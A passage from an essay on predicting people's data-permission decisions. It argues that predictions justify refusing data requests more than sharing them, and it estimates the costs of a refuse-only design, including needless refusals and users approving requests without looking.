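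The best argument for predicting people's permission decisions is that people often answer real prompts poorly too. A model trained on a few of someone's careful decisions might match her preferences better than the answers she gives in a hurry. This is a good reason to use predictions to withhold her data, but a weaker reason to use them to share it, because only sharing requires her consent.

A system could therefore use the model only to refuse requests. On the figures above, it would refuse 36 of 100 requests without asking the user and show her the other 64. It would share no data unless she approved it herself, but about ten of the refusals would be needless, and she would have to notice and correct them. She would want to allow about 59 of the 64 requests she saw, so she might also get used to approving them without looking, including the five she would want to refuse.
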